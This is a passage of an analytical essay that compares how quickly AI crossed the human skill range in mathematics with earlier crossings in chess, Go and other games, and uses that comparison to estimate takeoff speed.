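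The older pace shows roughly how large this jump is. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning half of those still open at any time would be settled within a century. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about 21 out of 100 in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, which is consistent with djbinder's count. Settling 32 would take about 56 years. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its data, but even in djbinder's own comparison, the six months brought more progress than the earlier 34 years.

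AlphaGo's lead was between four and 13 years, but that is relative to earlier programs, while the figure for mathematics is relative to human mathematicians. As with Alexander's imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, steady improvement could have produced a sudden rise in the number of open problems solved. The count is therefore strong evidence that the effects arrived suddenly, but much weaker evidence of a break in the underlying trend.

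### How mathematics compares with the games

The table compares these crossings with those in chess and Go. The last stretch is from master or professional level to champion in those games, and from Olympiad gold to the open problems of 2026 in mathematics.

| Skill | Start of crossing | End of crossing | Whole crossing | Last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1997 or 2006 | 40 or 49 years | 13 or 14 years |
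| Draughts | 1956–61 | 1994 | 33 to 38 years | no data |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 years | 5 to 19 months |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about 20 years | no data |
| Image classification | untrained person | trained person | 3 years | no data |
| Mathematics | 2023 or earlier | 2026 | about 3½ years | 12 to 16 months |

AI went from strong to best human level about as quickly in mathematics as in Go. At lower levels, Go programs took more than two decades to make the progress that language models made in mathematics in about two years. The date when language models reached beginner level in mathematics is uncertain by a year or two, which is too little to explain the difference.

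Spending explains part of the difference. By Ho and Whitfill's figures, OpenAI's spending on computing grew 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, or about 50-fold in three years. The computing power of chess programs grew by 38% a year, so a 50-fold increase took about 12 years. At OpenAI's rate, the growth in computing power from the first chess program to Deep Blue would have taken about ten years instead of 40. Progress in mathematics was still about three times faster than that.

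Language models also had an advantage over AlphaGo Zero because they learned from what people had written, including textbooks and research papers. The mathematician Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his own favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Imitating written knowledge can take a model through the lower levels quickly, but it can't by itself supply solutions that nobody had found, so it explains the first two years of the crossing better than the last.

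Breadth also helps, because a company that sells a model for programming can use the revenue to improve it at mathematics, whereas a better Go program was useful only for Go. A model's strengths still vary by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra has a record score for mathematics on Epoch AI's index but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software.

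Mathematics is more like a game than most work is, because software can verify each step of a formal proof. A model can therefore try many approaches and learn which ones succeed, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from wins and losses. This makes mathematics a favourable test of whether the lessons from games carry over. Sceptics worry most about tasks that have no such automatic check.

The data suggest that AI's success in mathematics extends beyond the most mechanical work, such as searching for a counterexample that disproves a general claim. Only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

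Professional Go players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, as djbinder points out, but a theorem that AI has proved is no longer open to anyone. However, a proof may change little outside mathematics for a long time. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he expected some uses to follow once people understood the new ideas. In Davidson's terms, mathematics has had a fast takeoff in capabilities but hardly any takeoff yet in impact.

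### Language models at chess

The kind of model that solves open problems can be mediocre at chess. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models play 32 games each against engines of different strengths. On the rating scale of the website Lichess, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. The median FIDE Master (a title two ranks below grandmaster) is rated 2470 and the median grandmaster 2730. By the rating formula, Gemini would score about 18 points in 100 games against that master and four or five against the grandmaster.

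Thirty-two games leave an uncertainty of at least 100 points either way, and both developers have since released stronger models. A mathematician who won Olympiad gold would not be surprised to lose to a chess master. It is unusual, though, that special-purpose programs had passed this level by the early 1980s, more than 40 years earlier, on far slower computers.

Earlier chess ratings of language models do not form a usable trend. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while *LLM CHESS* (2025) rates the much newer o3, at low reasoning effort, at about 758. The tests used different opponents, instructions and scales, so the gap of about 1,000 points doesn't mean that models got that much worse. Ratings that depend so much on the test set-up can't show when language models cross human level.

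A small model can do much better with the right training. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a language model to a neural network from the Leela chess project. The combined model examined the positions after its most promising moves, merged its findings into one explanation, and learned from that explanation. Seven rounds of this training raised its rating from 1782 to 2697, close to that of the median grandmaster, although the model is about a thousandth the size of the leading models. When the researchers removed the chess network from an early version, the model lost every game.

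This suggests that general models are weak at chess mainly because their developers have had little reason to train them for it. A model that can run other programs can run Stockfish. Christiano gave neglect as the reason for AlphaGo's sudden jump, and neglect may also explain why general models have stayed weak at chess. Such gaps should close quickly once developers work on them, so they are weak evidence about how long general AI will take.

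Other gaps are harder to dismiss. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models an hour to write a program that plays StarCraft. Programs by the best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of their games against three of the top human-written programs. An hour is very little time for this task, but models are supposed to be good at programming, and the test has a clear winner and allows practice games.

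### Work that a computer cannot check

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified answers. When Kapoor and others instead had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

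METR found a similar pattern, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take people. That length had been doubling every four months. At this pace, models would go in under four years from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a working year. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended tasks. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

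The gap also appears in ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the organisation's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

The usual explanation for AI's uneven progress across skills is the way it is trained. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can tell success from failure, which is why it has improved AI so much at mathematics and programming. If that is right, AI will pass people quickly wherever somebody finds a way to score the work automatically, and much more slowly elsewhere. Games would then predict the pace fairly well for skills that can be scored this way, but hardly at all for other skills.

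There are two reasons for caution. A test of open-ended work on one date shows a gap but not how fast it is closing, which is why Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat theirs. The line between the two kinds of work is also not as clear as it sounds. A computer can check a finished proof, but it can't determine which idea a model should try, and many people would have said that finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes insight and judgement. People still chose the problems in the October results. METR's tests came closer to measuring whether models can find questions worth asking, and models did badly on them.

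Kapoor and colleagues also expect institutions to slow the effects of new AI capabilities. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes seriously the possibility of AI improving itself but thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Rating histories can't test this claim about impact, because a chess engine's play can improve without any institution's approval.

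### The human range in takeoff models

Davidson's measure of takeoff speed has a range of its own, from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. To turn a range like this into a number of years, a forecaster needs to know how wide it is and how fast AI is improving. One way is to express both in computing power, counting better software as if it were extra hardware. Then

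years = log(width) / log(yearly growth)

where the width is the factor by which computing power must grow to get from one end to the other.

In chess, the range from beginner to the human record is 2,082 points wide. At 60 to 77 points per doubling, that is 27 to 35 doublings, or a factor of about 100 million to 30 billion. The range from master to the record takes a factor of only about 500 to 2,600. For Go, the forum estimate puts the trained human range at ten stones, which is a factor of about 1,000 at one doubling per stone.

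Multiplying OpenAI's 3.7-fold annual rise in spending by a threefold gain in software efficiency gives a growth rate of about 11-fold a year. Epoch AI's later estimate of a tenfold software gain raises that to 37-fold.

| Width of the range | Years at 11-fold growth | Years at 37-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, beginner to human record | 8 to 10 | 5 to 7 |
| Chess, master to human record | about 3 | about 2 |
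| Go, ten stones | about 3 | about 2 |
| A factor of ten | 1 | 0.6 |

These figures are illustrations, since nobody knows how many doublings separate the levels of a general skill. In them, the width of the human range matters more than the growth rate. Going from the lower growth rate to the higher one shortens each crossing by about a third, while the choice of range changes it by a factor of eight or more. People who disagree about the width will therefore get very different takeoff speeds from the same data on computing power and algorithms. The mathematics crossing, at about three and a half years, is closer to the times for the narrower ranges in the table.

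Uneven progress across skills lengthens the crossing. A takeoff in Davidson's sense begins when AI can do the easiest fifth of tasks and ends when it can also do the hardest. If AI took three years to cross the human range in each skill, but entered that range in the last skill ten years after the first, the whole process would take 13 years. No single game's rating history, however long, would show that ten-year gap. The formula also assumes steady growth, so AI that sped up AI research would shorten every figure in the table.
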